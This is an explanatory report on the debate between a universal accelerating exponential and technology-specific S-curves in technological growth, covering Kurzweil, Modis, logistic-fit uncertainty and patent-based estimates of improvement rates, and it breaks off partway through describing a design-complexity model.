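# Does technological growth follow one universal exponential or technology-specific S-curves?

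## What do the two views of technological growth claim?

Technological growth is the improvement of technologies over time and their spread through an economy. For more than a century, engineers, historians and economists have looked for regular patterns in it, because these would help them estimate what machines will do and cost decades ahead. One view holds that technology as a whole follows a single accelerating trend that continues from one invention to the next. The other holds that each technology starts slowly, grows fast for a while and then levels off, with its own growth rate and upper limit.

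The idea that technological growth accelerates predates the computer. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, cite the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling of coal output and later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The S-curve, in which growth eventually levels off, came from biology. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, mentions that it was used to describe rabbit populations in a fenced field and epidemics, and then the spread of new technologies, to which J. C. Fisher and R. H. Pry applied it in 1971.

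Neither view has an agreed name, so this report uses "transcendentalist" for the belief that one accelerating trend outlasts the limits of every particular technology. It uses "realist" for the belief that each technology has its own growth curve and ceiling, so forecasters must assess each one separately. These views are opposite ends of a range, and the writers discussed below describe themselves in other terms. For example, Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, calls people who share his outlook "singularitarians".

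### Exponential, superexponential and logistic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every period. Its doubling time is then constant, and its graph is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by a fixed factor. Growth is superexponential when the percentage rises over time, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

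Hyperbolic growth is an extreme case that would reach infinity at a finite date. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg describes a model in which knowledge X grows at the rate gX^φ, where g is a constant. Growth is exponential and X stays finite when φ equals 1, but X reaches infinity in finite time if φ is even slightly above 1. Sandberg notes that few people, if any, think infinite progress is plausible, but he argues that such a model can still fit for a while, then fail as some neglected factor takes over.

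Logistic growth obeys a different rule. Its speed depends both on how much growth has already happened and on how much remains, so it is slow at the start, fastest in the middle and slow again at the end. The formula is

X(t) = L / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling, a sets the steepness, and t₀ is the inflection point, the moment at which X stands at half of L. Long before t₀ the formula reduces to a plain exponential. The logistic is the symmetric standard case of a larger family, the S-curves.

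The table follows three invented quantities that all start at 1. The exponential quantity doubles every period. The superexponential quantity grows by 100 percent in the first period, 120 percent in the second, 140 percent in the third, and so on. The logistic quantity initially grows at almost the same rate as the exponential but cannot exceed 100.

| Period | Exponential | Superexponential | Logistic |
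|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 27.5 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 231 | 39.3 |
| 8 | 256 | 2,509 | 72.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 34,327 | 91.2 |

At period 2 the exponential and the logistic are practically the same number. By period 10 the exponential is eleven times as large.

### What is it that grows?

These formulas fit anything one can count, and people who write about technological growth count quite different things.

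One is performance, meaning what a technology can do or what it costs per unit of function. Examples include the number of transistors on a chip and calculations per second per thousand dollars. Any ceiling on performance comes from physics or expense, and usually nobody knows beforehand where it lies. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a 2024 review of extrapolation methods, defines L in this setting as the upper limit to technological progress.

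Adoption, or diffusion, is the spread of a technology among its users. It has a ceiling, since no more than 100 percent of households can own a refrigerator, but that ceiling doesn't determine how fast adoption will rise or at what level, up to 100 percent, it will stop. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) examines diffusion in energy, starting from the premise that forecasters have systematically underestimated the technologies that matter most for replacing fossil fuels.

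Technological progress as a whole is the hardest to measure because it has no natural unit. Kurzweil speaks of the rate at which fundamental approaches replace one another, while Modis counts milestones in history. Economists would use productivity, the output obtained from a given input, which Fisher and Severini consider perhaps the closest available proxy.

Evidence about one of these does not carry over to the others. Once everyone owns a telephone, adoption stops, but telephones may keep improving for decades. Yet both sides mix them. Kurzweil charts the number of internet hosts alongside the speed of computers. Modis draws his S-curves from transistor counts, internet users, American GDP, world population and deaths in car accidents.

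### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil has given the fullest statement of the transcendentalist view. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes a feedback in which people use the methods produced by one stage of technology to create the next, so the rate of progress rises with the level already reached. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he gives the example of computers. Engineers designed the first ones on paper and assembled them by hand, while later engineers design new ones on workstations that work out many of the details. In a second feedback, people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and the growth rate itself begins to grow. Kurzweil calls the result "double" exponential growth, a form of superexponential growth.

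Kurzweil also writes this as a small model. Computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, W, and W accumulates at a rate proportional to V. This yields ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers, N, also rises exponentially, and W accumulates in proportion to N times V, growth becomes superexponential. The growth rate rises exponentially in the curve Kurzweil fits to twentieth-century machines, but only linearly in the closed formula he prints. The equations contain no term for diminishing returns or for any limit, so they can't show whether growth has a ceiling.

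Kurzweil then turns to technology in general. He estimates that the rate of "paradigm shift", the replacement of one basic technical approach by another, doubles about every ten years, and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring some 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. (A fixed ten-year doubling gives nearly 15,000, but he holds that the acceleration is itself speeding up.) He uses "the Singularity" to mean the period in which change becomes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. Despite the name, he does not expect hyperbolic growth, and writes that growth rates will remain finite, though they will look vertical to unenhanced humans.

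The range of technology the law covers varies across Kurzweil's writings. In 2001 he applied it to "all of technology", adding that information technologies allow the most precise measurement. In a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier on the website Edge, he gave it a much narrower scope: "It is specifically the processing and movement of information that is growing exponentially." He granted there that transport is at the top of an S-curve, and attributed this to demand, because communication now serves many of the purposes for which people once had to travel. In the 2005 book he again took a broad view, extending acceleration to biological technologies and the size of the economy.

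The explanation for transport may well be correct, but defenders of the law could use the same explanation whenever a technology stalls, because they can nearly always point to some information technology that made further progress unnecessary. It is safer to split the law into two claims. Many steep curves support the narrow claim, that the law holds for computing, communication and related technologies. The broad claim is true only if the law also holds for technologies such as aircraft and steel.

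Kurzweil largely agrees with his critics about individual technologies. He writes that each paradigm follows an S-curve, growing exponentially until it exhausts its potential. He includes Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and he expected it to end no later than 2019. In his view, the overall trend continues because new paradigms replace old ones. As one approach nears its limit, the pressure to find another increases, and the new approach starts its own S-curve. He believes this has happened through five paradigms of computing since 1890.

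Kurzweil addresses the objection that a species in a new habitat, such as rabbits in Australia, multiplies exponentially only until food and space run out. He argues that technology differs because its main resources, the tools left by earlier stages and the variety of human ingenuity and market conditions, are not fixed. He accepts that there are limits to what matter and energy can compute, but he expects them to become an issue within a couple of centuries, not in this one.

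### Modis: "There are Only S-Curves"

Theodore Modis, a physicist who turned to forecasting, has opposed Kurzweil for two decades. He reviewed *The Singularity Is Near* for the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, and Kurzweil built an early and central chart in that book on data Modis had collected.

Modis titles one section of the 2012 chapter "There are No Exponentials. There are Only S-Curves", and he means it literally. He argues that natural growth under competition follows a logistic curve, and that an apparent exponential is the early part of a logistic whose ceiling is not yet visible. He fits the realist pole imperfectly because he believes in a universal law as well as separate ceilings. He applies the same law to rabbits, rumours, oil and microchips, whereas someone who took each case entirely on its merits would not know in advance that the curve must be an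 S.

Modis tries to estimate how much growth is left. Kurzweil had written that technology is nearing the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable. Modis replies that an exponential has no knee, since the apparent bend moves when the scale of the plot changes. If the knee is instead defined as the point at which growth begins to affect society seriously, he places it at between 7 and 13 percent of the eventual ceiling for American oil production, transistors per chip and world population. That leaves a further increase of 14-fold at most. For oil, he dates the knee to the early 1930s, when cars had replaced nearly all horses in personal transport.

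A factor of 14 falls far short of a Singularity. The figure is also only as reliable as the ceilings used to calculate it, and Modis set one of those himself by constraining the transistor curve to flatten by the late 2020s. He also admits that the definition of the knee is subjective.

Modis agrees that S-curves follow one another, each beginning where the last left off, and cites Italy's railways, which grew in three waves. But his more important argument is that the envelope of such a series is also an S-curve, and eventually saturates too. He still held this position in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), where he fitted a logistic curve to historical milestones and found that it was about half complete in 1990.

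Kurzweil and Modis draw opposite conclusions from the shrinking interval between paradigms. Kurzweil takes it as a sign of acceleration, while Modis takes it as a sign that growth is nearing its limit. In Modis's construction, the component curves last longest around the middle of the envelope and get shorter as it approaches its ceiling. When their life cycles have fallen to 30 percent of the longest, he puts the envelope at about 87 percent of its final height. Shrinking intervals therefore cannot settle the disagreement without a measurement of the envelope itself.

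General reasoning about limits cannot settle the question either. Sandberg points out that exponential growth in anything that needs physical resources must end, because even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light gains volume only with the cube of time. He finds an upper limit less obvious for knowledge or culture. The stock of useful facts about nature might be finite, in which case discovery would follow a logistic curve, but nobody knows how large the stock is. According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil maintains that he and Modis disagree only about how long the S-curves will take to level off. That somewhat understates the gap, because they also disagree about what happens after a technology saturates, but both accept that single technologies do saturate.

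### Is the disagreement about facts at all?

Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, study the debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or surpasses humans across a range of tasks. They sort the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations.

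Each camp has a strong and a weak variant. Strong transformationalists, such as Kurzweil and Vernor Vinge, regard the change as inevitable. Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, was the first to argue in print that a technological singularity was bound to come. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is a weak transformationalist because he considers the change likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. Weak skeptics, most notably Modis, forecast the distant future but prefer a different rate or model. Strong skeptics distrust long-range forecasting. The AI scholar Margaret Boden thinks it misguided, and the economist Daron Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years.

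In Fisher and Severini's account, the camps disagree on three questions that technical knowledge of AI cannot answer: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technology in the long run grows exponentially, grows steadily or stagnates. They describe the last as a race between innovations and bottlenecks, which are obstacles in one field that hold up progress in others. Technology reaches a singularity if innovations multiply faster, stagnates if bottlenecks do, and grows steadily if the two keep pace. Fisher and Severini do not think the answer to any of the three questions can be scientifically proved.

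The case rests on a close reading of prominent authors, without asking experts why they believe what they do. It is therefore good evidence that assumptions about history run through the arguments, but weaker evidence that those assumptions outweigh technical judgement. The best-documented point concerns Bostrom's use of surveys. He set Kurzweil's extrapolations aside and relied on polls of researchers, but only 31 percent responded to the more recent poll, and about 68 percent of those respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised. The polls may therefore reflect the same assumption that Bostrom wanted to avoid.

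Fisher and Severini are equally critical of the S-curve. A logistic curve suits a percentage, which has a built-in maximum, but applying one to history at large assumes the ceiling that the exercise was supposed to demonstrate. Even for percentages, the estimated ceiling can be wrong. Modis put the ceiling for internet use in the United States at 72 percent of the population, while Fisher and Severini give the present figure as about 92 percent.

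However, that last example counts against their own thesis, because data contradicted Modis. They also cite a measurement that bears directly on whether progress is speeding up: the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity halves roughly every 13 years. No one can prove what technology will do by 2080, but much of the dispute is about past growth, which can be checked against records.

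### Four claims that data can test

Four separate propositions tend to travel together under the heading of "exponential technology". Any of them could be true while another is false.

1. All technologies grow at the same rate. This is what a universal exponential would mean if one took the phrase at its word, and Kurzweil does not believe it. In 2001 he had the price-performance of computers doubling every year, the power of wireless communication every 10 to 11 months, and the dimensions of devices shrinking by a factor of 5.6 per decade, which is a halving about every four years. Annual rates of improvement for a large number of technologies would answer the question directly.

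2. They share a shape. Modis is the firmest believer, though Kurzweil also gives every paradigm an S. Working forecasters are less uniform. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* sorts the growth curves in use into S-shaped, exponential and experience curves (the last relate cost or performance to accumulated production), and divides the S-curves again into symmetric, asymmetric and flexible types. For the claim to hold, one family would have to fit better than its rivals across many technologies.

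3. Each technology reaches a ceiling. Both men accept this, and it is easy to confirm in hindsight. It becomes useful for forecasting only when someone names the height or the date before the curve bends, as Modis did for the internet and Kurzweil for Moore's law.

4. Successors keep the overall trend going. The transcendentalist view needs only this claim, and here Kurzweil and Modis part. Kurzweil expects a new paradigm to restore exponential growth each time. Modis expects lulls between the curves and, in the end, a flat envelope. Either can explain away a bad result: Kurzweil by pointing to a paradigm still to come, Modis by starting a fresh S-curve when growth passes his ceiling, as he allowed for the internet. A fair test therefore fixes one function in advance, such as calculations per second per dollar, follows it through several changes of technology, and compares the growth rate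 after each change with the rate before.

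## When can data distinguish an exponential from an early S-curve?

An S-curve looks like an exponential early on, so a forecaster who wants to predict its ceiling needs to know how long the resemblance lasts. For the logistic curve, this can be calculated with simple algebra.

### How a logistic curve departs from an exponential

With y for the growing quantity and k for the steepness, the logistic formula from the previous section becomes

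y = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

where exp(x) means e to the power x. The growth rate of y, as a fraction of its current level, is

k(1 − y/L)

The rate starts close to k. It has fallen by a tenth when y reaches a tenth of the ceiling, and by half at half the ceiling.

The level of the curve falls behind by the same fraction. Long before the inflection point t₀, the exp term in the formula is far larger than 1, so y is almost equal to E = L exp(k(t − t₀)). This is the matching exponential, the path y would have followed without a ceiling. Dividing one by the other gives

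y / E = 1 / (1 + exp(k(t − t₀))) = 1 − y/L

A logistic curve is below the exponential that matches its early growth by exactly the fraction y/L, where y is the curve's current level and L is its ceiling. The shortfall is 1 percent at 1 percent of the ceiling, 10 percent at 10 percent, and 50 percent at the inflection point, which is at half the ceiling.

The table follows a quantity that at first doubles every year, which means k is about 0.69.

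| Share of ceiling reached | Years since 1% | Doubling time at the current growth rate | Ceiling as a multiple of the current level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 1.0 years | 100 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 1.1 years | 10 |
| 25% | 5.0 | 1.3 years | 4 |
| 50% | 6.6 | 2.0 years | 2 |
| 90% | 9.8 | 10 years | 1.1 |

The quantity takes about 3.5 years to go from 1 to 10 percent of its ceiling, and about 3.2 more to reach the inflection point. Data from before it reaches 1 percent barely help distinguish the S-curve from an exponential. If the quantity started at a millionth of its ceiling, it would grow ten-thousand-fold over about 13 years while staying within 1 percent of an exponential. A long straight line on a logarithmic plot is therefore not evidence that the ceiling is far away.

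Suppose that each measurement is typically off by 10 percent. At a tenth of the ceiling, the shortfall is only as large as one typical error. Detection comes even later because forecasters don't know the matching exponential. They have to fit one to the data, and the fitted curve hides part of the slowdown by having a lower growth rate. Suppose they have five perfectly accurate annual readings of the same quantity, from 1 to 14 percent of the ceiling. The best-fitting exponential on a logarithmic scale grows by 93 percent a year instead of 100, and it misses none of the readings by more than about 2 percent. With two more readings, which take the quantity to 39 percent of its ceiling, the largest miss is 11 percent, about the size of the noise. It reaches 20 percent only with the next reading, just past the inflection point. More frequent readings would help if their errors were independent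 of one another.

Modis fitted an exponential and a logistic to cumulative American oil production and found that the exponential did about as well as the logistic from 1859 to 1951. By 1951, cumulative production had reached about 20 percent of the ceiling he estimated.

### Where is the "knee"?

The same algebra can be used to test Modis's argument that a trend at its "knee" has at most 14-fold growth ahead of it. He expresses the gap as a percentage of the logistic rather than of the exponential, which gives slightly larger figures: 11.1 percent at a tenth of the ceiling and 15 percent at 13 percent of it. He takes 15 percent as the gap at which nobody could still confuse the two curves. By that standard, a trend that still looks exponential must be below 13 percent of its ceiling, so its ceiling is at least seven times its present level.

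But this only sets a minimum for the ceiling, and an argument against the Singularity needs a maximum. A trend at a thousandth of 1 percent of its ceiling looks just as exponential as one at 10 percent, and it can still grow 100,000-fold. Modis gets his maximum from a separate premise that no growth process can seriously affect society before it reaches about a tenth of its ceiling. He supports this with an analogy to infant mortality, in which a seedling less than a tenth as tall as the mature tree may be eaten by rabbits or trampled.

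His three cases do not test the premise independently, because he first had to assume or fit a ceiling for each one. For transistors, he starts from Gordon Moore's expectation of three more generations of chips. Three doublings make a factor of eight, so this assumption puts the current level at 12.5 percent of the ceiling.

The logistic formula doesn't connect a technology's effect on society with its distance from a final limit. A computer's usefulness depends on what it can calculate, not on what the most powerful possible computer could do. Kurzweil could therefore accept all the algebra and place the knee at a millionth of the ceiling. The argument still supports a sevenfold rise as a minimum, but this favours neither man, because Kurzweil expects a much larger rise and Modis cannot rule one out.

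### The Fisher-Pry transformation

Fisher and Pry, who applied the logistic to the spread of new technologies, also found a way to turn the entire curve into a straight line. Instead of y itself, one plots the logarithm of the ratio between the growth achieved and the growth remaining:

ln(y / (L − y)) = k(t − t₀)

In the yearly doubling example, this ratio is 1 to 99 at 1 percent of the ceiling, 1 to 9 at 10 percent and 1 to 1 at the inflection point. It keeps doubling every year even when y has almost stopped growing. The line has slope k and crosses zero at t₀, so a forecaster who knows L can estimate both k and t₀ by ordinary linear regression.

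That condition is easiest to meet for market shares, which cannot exceed 100 percent. For the speed of a computer or the world's solar capacity, the forecaster has to guess the ceiling, L, and a bad guess is hard to detect from early data. Suppose the quantity that doubles yearly has grown from 1 to 10 percent of its true ceiling. Assuming a ceiling half as high as the true one bends the line very slightly upward, and assuming one ten times too high bends it very slightly downward. In both cases the ratio departs from a straight line by only about 3 percent. The slopes differ by about 8 percent, even though the two assumed ceilings differ by a factor of 20.

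### Why early data say so little about the ceiling

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general explanation. It describes the growth rate of any S-curve as k multiplied by a damping term, which starts at 1 and falls to zero at the ceiling. Early data reveal k but contain little information about damping, because hardly any has happened yet.

For the logistic, the damping term is 1 − y/L, where L is the ceiling, so it starts falling immediately. If we assume the curve is logistic, three perfectly accurate readings are enough to calculate L. But Sandberg and colleagues construct S-curves in which damping does not begin until y reaches half the ceiling. Up to that point, each curve is a pure exponential, and we couldn't calculate L from any number of perfect readings.

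Something similar could happen when a technology spreads among different kinds of people. The first buyers are enthusiasts, and if later buyers respond to different things, sales to the enthusiasts carry no information about where adoption will stop. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic in two groups, one with 10 percent of the population and the other with 90 percent. Two quite different sets of assumptions about immunity and incubation produced the same case numbers for 18 days, then sharply diverging totals.

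Even if we assume growth is logistic, noisy data can leave the ceiling uncertain. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), a statistical study that includes simulated logistic growth, found an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling when the data covered only the early and middle parts of the curve.

### How uncertain is a fitted ceiling?

Together with Alain Debecker, Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, tried to quantify the error. They generated artificial logistic data, added random noise and carried out some 35,000 fits, varying the size of the noise and how much of the curve the data covered. The result was a set of tables in which forecasters can look up the uncertainty of each parameter. As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better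 than 10 percent, the ceiling is uncertain by less than 20 percent, at 90 percent confidence. (Modis later gave the confidence level as 95 percent.)

Needing data from half the curve makes it hard to predict a slowdown in advance. In a passage for the review *Forecasting* (2020), Modis mentions the view that no estimate of a final level is trustworthy before the midpoint. Real data may also be less accurate than the rule requires. When Modis updated his curve for American AIDS victims after ten years, the official figures he had used had changed by up to 80 percent. The artificial data also all came from logistic curves, so the tables cannot account for the possibility that the real process follows some other curve.

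Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low, as Modis (2007) warns in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*. He compensates by running several fits that weight the data differently and keeping the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low after ten years. He points out that this was within the expected error, which is a fair defense of a single forecast. But a general tendency toward low ceilings matters for his case against Kurzweil, which depends on fitted ceilings.

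In chapter 3 of the 2026 Oxford doctoral thesis on S-curves, Wagenvoort used simulations to measure the bias. They followed a logistic with a known ceiling and an initial growth rate of 0.3 a year, or a doubling time of about 2.3 years. Early in the curve, random errors were about 10 percent of the level. Each simulated series had 50 annual readings and stopped at a point between 1 and 95 percent of the ceiling, with 10,000 series for each stopping point. Wagenvoort then estimated all the parameters together, choosing the ceiling that brought the Fisher-Pry plot closest to a straight line.

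For series that stopped at 5 percent of the ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was only 0.4 times the true value, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.2 to 0.55 times. A typical forecast was therefore for eightfold growth with an inflection point seven years ahead, when the true figures were twentyfold and ten years. The estimates stayed too low until the data covered 30 to 40 percent of the curve.

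Estimates of the growth rate were about right at every stage, so the forecasts followed the true curve until it reached about 20 percent of its ceiling. After that, they were too low. Wagenvoort sees this as a statistical basis for Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

A second method, fitting the logistic directly to the untransformed data, was less biased but far more erratic. With data up to 5 percent of the ceiling, its median estimate of the ceiling was 0.7 times the true value, and the middle half of its estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the true value. Two forecasters using this method on data that differ only in random errors might therefore disagree about whether saturation is near or growth has almost unlimited room.

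Wagenvoort attributes the low bias to the geometry of S-curves and shows that it also appears with the Gompertz curve, an asymmetric S-curve that slows down earlier than the logistic. But in tests in the thesis's appendices, where errors were proportional to the level and Wagenvoort fitted the logarithms of the data, noise of 0.1 produced almost no bias, and the underestimation became comparable only at 0.25. With very large noise and only 20 readings, the bias was upward. Underestimating the ceiling is therefore a common error, but its size depends on the noise and the fitting method. The inability to estimate L precisely from early data is more general.

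### Can a forecaster correct the bias?

Wagenvoort's correction relies on the growth rate and noise, which can be estimated well from early data. The forecaster fits the curve to the real data, then simulates many logistic curves with the estimated growth rate and noise, cuts them off at different stages, and fits each one. The simulated ceilings are known, so the forecaster can calculate the average ratio of estimated to true ceiling at each stage. They identify the stage of the real data by comparing the time between the last reading and the estimated inflection point with the same interval in the simulations. They then divide the original ceiling estimate by the ratio for that stage and re-estimate the other parameters. If fitted ceilings average 0.4 times the true value at that stage, the correction multiplies the estimate by 2.5.

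In simulations that stopped at 5 percent of the ceiling, the correction brought the median estimate of the ceiling close to the true value. The middle half of the corrected estimates ranged from about 0.6 to 1.25 times the true value, so an individual forecast could still be badly wrong.

The method requires the forecaster to know what kind of errors the data contain, and those errors must scale with the curve. If their absolute size is fixed instead, realistic simulations require the true ceiling, which is what the forecaster is trying to find. Growth must also follow a single S-curve without structural breaks, and the noise must be moderate. The method performed worse when Wagenvoort doubled the noise from 0.1 to 0.2, and the estimated noise in real solar power data was about 0.52. Wagenvoort leaves a systematic trial on historical technologies with known final levels to future research.

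The correction also assumes that a ceiling exists. It would produce a value for L even if the growth were truly exponential, so it can't be used to decide whether growth is logistic.

Sandberg and colleagues put more faith in outside knowledge of the process. To illustrate, they repeatedly took five noisy readings from before the inflection point of a logistic whose ceiling was 1. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they supplied the correct rate. This is weaker support than it appears, because they had assumed beforehand that any ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely. The average of that range is 1, so an estimate that ignored the readings would have been exactly right. More cautiously, they also advise treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound when damping sets in slowly at first.

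### What does a good fit show?

A logistic with an extremely high ceiling is practically an exponential, so a logistic can always fit a growing series at least as well as an exponential by the same measure of fit. A better fit is evidence of an S-curve only if the improvement is larger than the logistic's extra parameter would produce by fitting noise.

A logistic curve fits American GDP much better than an exponential does. Modis measured the misfit of each curve with chi-square, where lower is better, and got 1,112 for the logistic and 3,250 for the exponential. He concluded that growth would slow progressively from 2013 onward. The comparison is good evidence that a single constant growth rate describes the past poorly. It is much weaker evidence that GDP has a ceiling, because a logistic could also fit better than an exponential if growth had dropped to a lower but steady rate.

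The same figures can even produce very different, incompatible forecasts. Modis fitted one S-curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and another to its cumulative revenue. The first predicts that the company settles at a stable size, and the second that its income eventually falls towards zero. Modis chose between the forecasts by judging what sort of enterprise Microsoft was, which he could not determine from the fits.

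By Modis's standard, a good fit over a large section of an S-curve justifies treating the process as logistic. This is reasonable once the data extend well past the inflection point, because they then include the slowdown. In *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024), for example, cumulative American oil production covers 85 percent of the fitted logistic, and the estimated uncertainty in the ceiling is only ±2.8 percent at 95 percent confidence. But the series includes only oil extracted by the traditional method. Even a precise ceiling applies only to the technology the forecaster chose to count, and a new extraction method can raise total output above it.

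A good fit to early data supports an estimate of the current growth rate and a forecast for the next few years. It does not show that growth has no ceiling, as a fitted exponential implies, or that the ceiling is at the level where a fitted logistic flattens.

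## Do technologies improve at their own rates, and does improvement level off?

In many fields of technology, performance has improved exponentially for decades, at a rate particular to each field. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, call this pattern the generalised Moore's law. The law is consistent with the realist view that rates differ between fields, but not with the realist view that improvement levels off, because it has no ceiling.

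The law can be written as

Q(t) = Q₀ exp(k(t − t₀))

where Q is performance, Q₀ is its value at the starting date t₀, and k is a constant that differs between fields. Each field is a "technological domain", meaning all the devices or processes that perform one function using one body of knowledge. Q follows only the record holders, so if one firm's product stops improving and a rival's overtakes it, Q keeps rising.

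In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) tested the law on 28 domains by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of performance over time. They checked each fit by its r², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, and by confidence intervals from two statistical tests. All 28 fits were of high quality.

They also examined whether effort, rather than time, drove the improvement. When performance and effort both grow exponentially, performance also follows a power law in effort, so both explanations fit the data. But in some domains performance grew exponentially even though the number of patents, one of their measures of effort, did not. Replacing time with patents gave equally good fits in fewer than half of the 28 domains. Magee and colleagues concluded that an exponential in time better describes long-run change across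 many designs, and suggested that experience curves may be more relevant to a single design made in a single factory.

According to IPWatchdog, a news site about patents, related research found that optical and wireless communications, 3-D printing and MRI were among the fastest-improving of 28 technology domains. Batteries, wind turbines and combustion engines improved more slowly.

### Estimating rates from patents

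Measuring k directly requires decades of comparable performance figures, and hardly anyone has collected them for software or clinical medicine. The domains with measured rates account for less than 15 percent of American patents, so Singh and colleagues estimated rates for the other domains from their patents.

Singh and colleagues first divided the patent system into domains. American patents are classified under both a national and an international system. The researchers paired every national class with every international class and looked for patents that belonged to both. They kept a pair as a domain if it held at least 100 patents and more patents than chance would produce. This gave 1,757 domains, which contain 97 percent of the 5.1 million patents they studied, issued between 1976 and 2015.

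Next they measured how central each patent is in the network of citations. A patent is central if many of the citation paths that connect other patents run through it. Citation habits vary by year and field, so they compared each patent's centrality with its values in 1,000 randomised versions of the network. They then converted the result to a rank between 0 and 1 among patents granted in the same year. The average rank in a domain, X, goes into an equation they fitted to 30 technologies with measured rates:

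k = exp(6.22X − 4.97)

A further factor corrects for the conversion from logarithms. Each increase of 0.1 in X raises the estimated rate by 86 percent. The method is based on the idea that domains with central patents probably benefit more from advances elsewhere.

In earlier work by Triulzi and colleagues, a closely related version of this average had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the measured rates. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) had found a correlation of 0.76 using a different patent measure. A correlation of 0.8 means centrality accounts for 64 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the rate, which is enough to separate fast domains from slow ones, but individual estimates can be quite inaccurate. The highest estimates are also the hardest to check, because they are for software.

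### How far apart are the rates?

The table gives some of the estimates by Singh and colleagues as doubling times. For comparison, growth of 5 percent a year means doubling in about 14 years, 25 percent in about 3 years and 40 percent in about 2.

| Domain | Estimated improvement per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical hair removal and skin treatment | 1.9% | 37 years |
| Oil and gas drilling | 6.5% | 11 years |
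| Electric motors | 8.8% | 8 years |
| Non-aqueous batteries and fuel cells | 13.3% | 5.6 years |
| Internal combustion engines | 14.0% | 5.3 years |
| Medical diagnostics | 23.1% | 3.3 years |
| Solid-state memory | 41.2% | 2.0 years |
| Routing in packet-switched networks | 113.9% | 11 months |
| Network management for client-server applications | 228.8% | 7 months |

Singh and colleagues describe these figures as percentage changes per year, and the doubling times are calculated on that basis. But they use their equation to estimate the exponent k. If the percentages are values of k, the fastest domain doubles in under 4 months instead of 7, while the doubling times of the slow domains hardly change.

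Most domains improve slowly, with more than 60 percent improving by less than 12.5 percent a year and nearly 83 percent by less than 25 percent. A small number of very fast domains raise the average to 19 percent. The curve that Singh and colleagues fitted to the distribution has a median of about 12 percent, or a doubling time of roughly six years. Only 201 of the 1,757 domains improve faster than the 36.5 percent a year that Singh and colleagues use for integrated circuits. More than half of those 201 are in computing and communications, and all of the 20 fastest involve software. The 20 slowest include candles, handles, clothes hangers and tow hitches.

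Directly measured rates of improvement also differ widely. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, collected performance records for 25 technologies in six markets: lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. They fitted an exponential to each technology and found that incandescent lamps improved by 2 percent a year, doubling in performance in about 35 years, while wireless data transfer doubled in a little over one year.

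They also tested Kryder's law, under which the density of information on hard drives doubles about every 13 months, but magnetic storage took 28 months to double over the period they studied. They concluded that neither Kryder's law nor Moore's law holds for all technologies, even within a single market.

Technologies therefore do not all grow at the same rate. This conclusion would hold even if the patent estimates were wrong by a factor of two in many domains, because the fastest estimated rate is more than 100 times the slowest. A forecaster can infer very little about how engines or drilling will improve from how fast chips have improved.

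### Does each technology keep its own rate?

The generalised Moore's law also requires k to stay roughly constant within a domain. Singh and colleagues accept random fluctuations around the exponential, and think these explain why short stretches of data can look like S-curves.

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* casts doubt on the idea that technologies improve at a constant rate. It re-examines six trends that earlier researchers had fitted with exponentials and finds that doubling times shrank in all six. Its statistical model allows errors in neighbouring years to be related. However, each series consists of world records, whichever technology set them, so the acceleration could come from one technology replacing another, even if no single technology sped up.

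Sood and colleagues report a different kind of acceleration, in which newer technologies improve faster than older ones. Across their sample, growth rates correlate with calendar time at over 0.6. But many of the old technologies are lamps and many of the new ones are digital, so the effect of age is hard to separate from the effect of field. Within a single market, the pattern is less clear. LEDs, introduced in 1965, improved by 13 percent a year, much faster than incandescent lamps from 1879, but microwave-powered lamps, introduced in 1989, improved by only 1 percent a year. Among monitors, the cathode-ray tube of 1929 improved faster than the organic LED display of 1971.

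### Why do some technologies improve faster?

One proposed cause is the degree to which the parts of a design depend on one another. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, built a simple model of this. A technology consists of many components, each with its own cost, and changing one component affects the cost of d components in total, including itself. An attempt at innovation has three steps:

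1. Pick a component at random.
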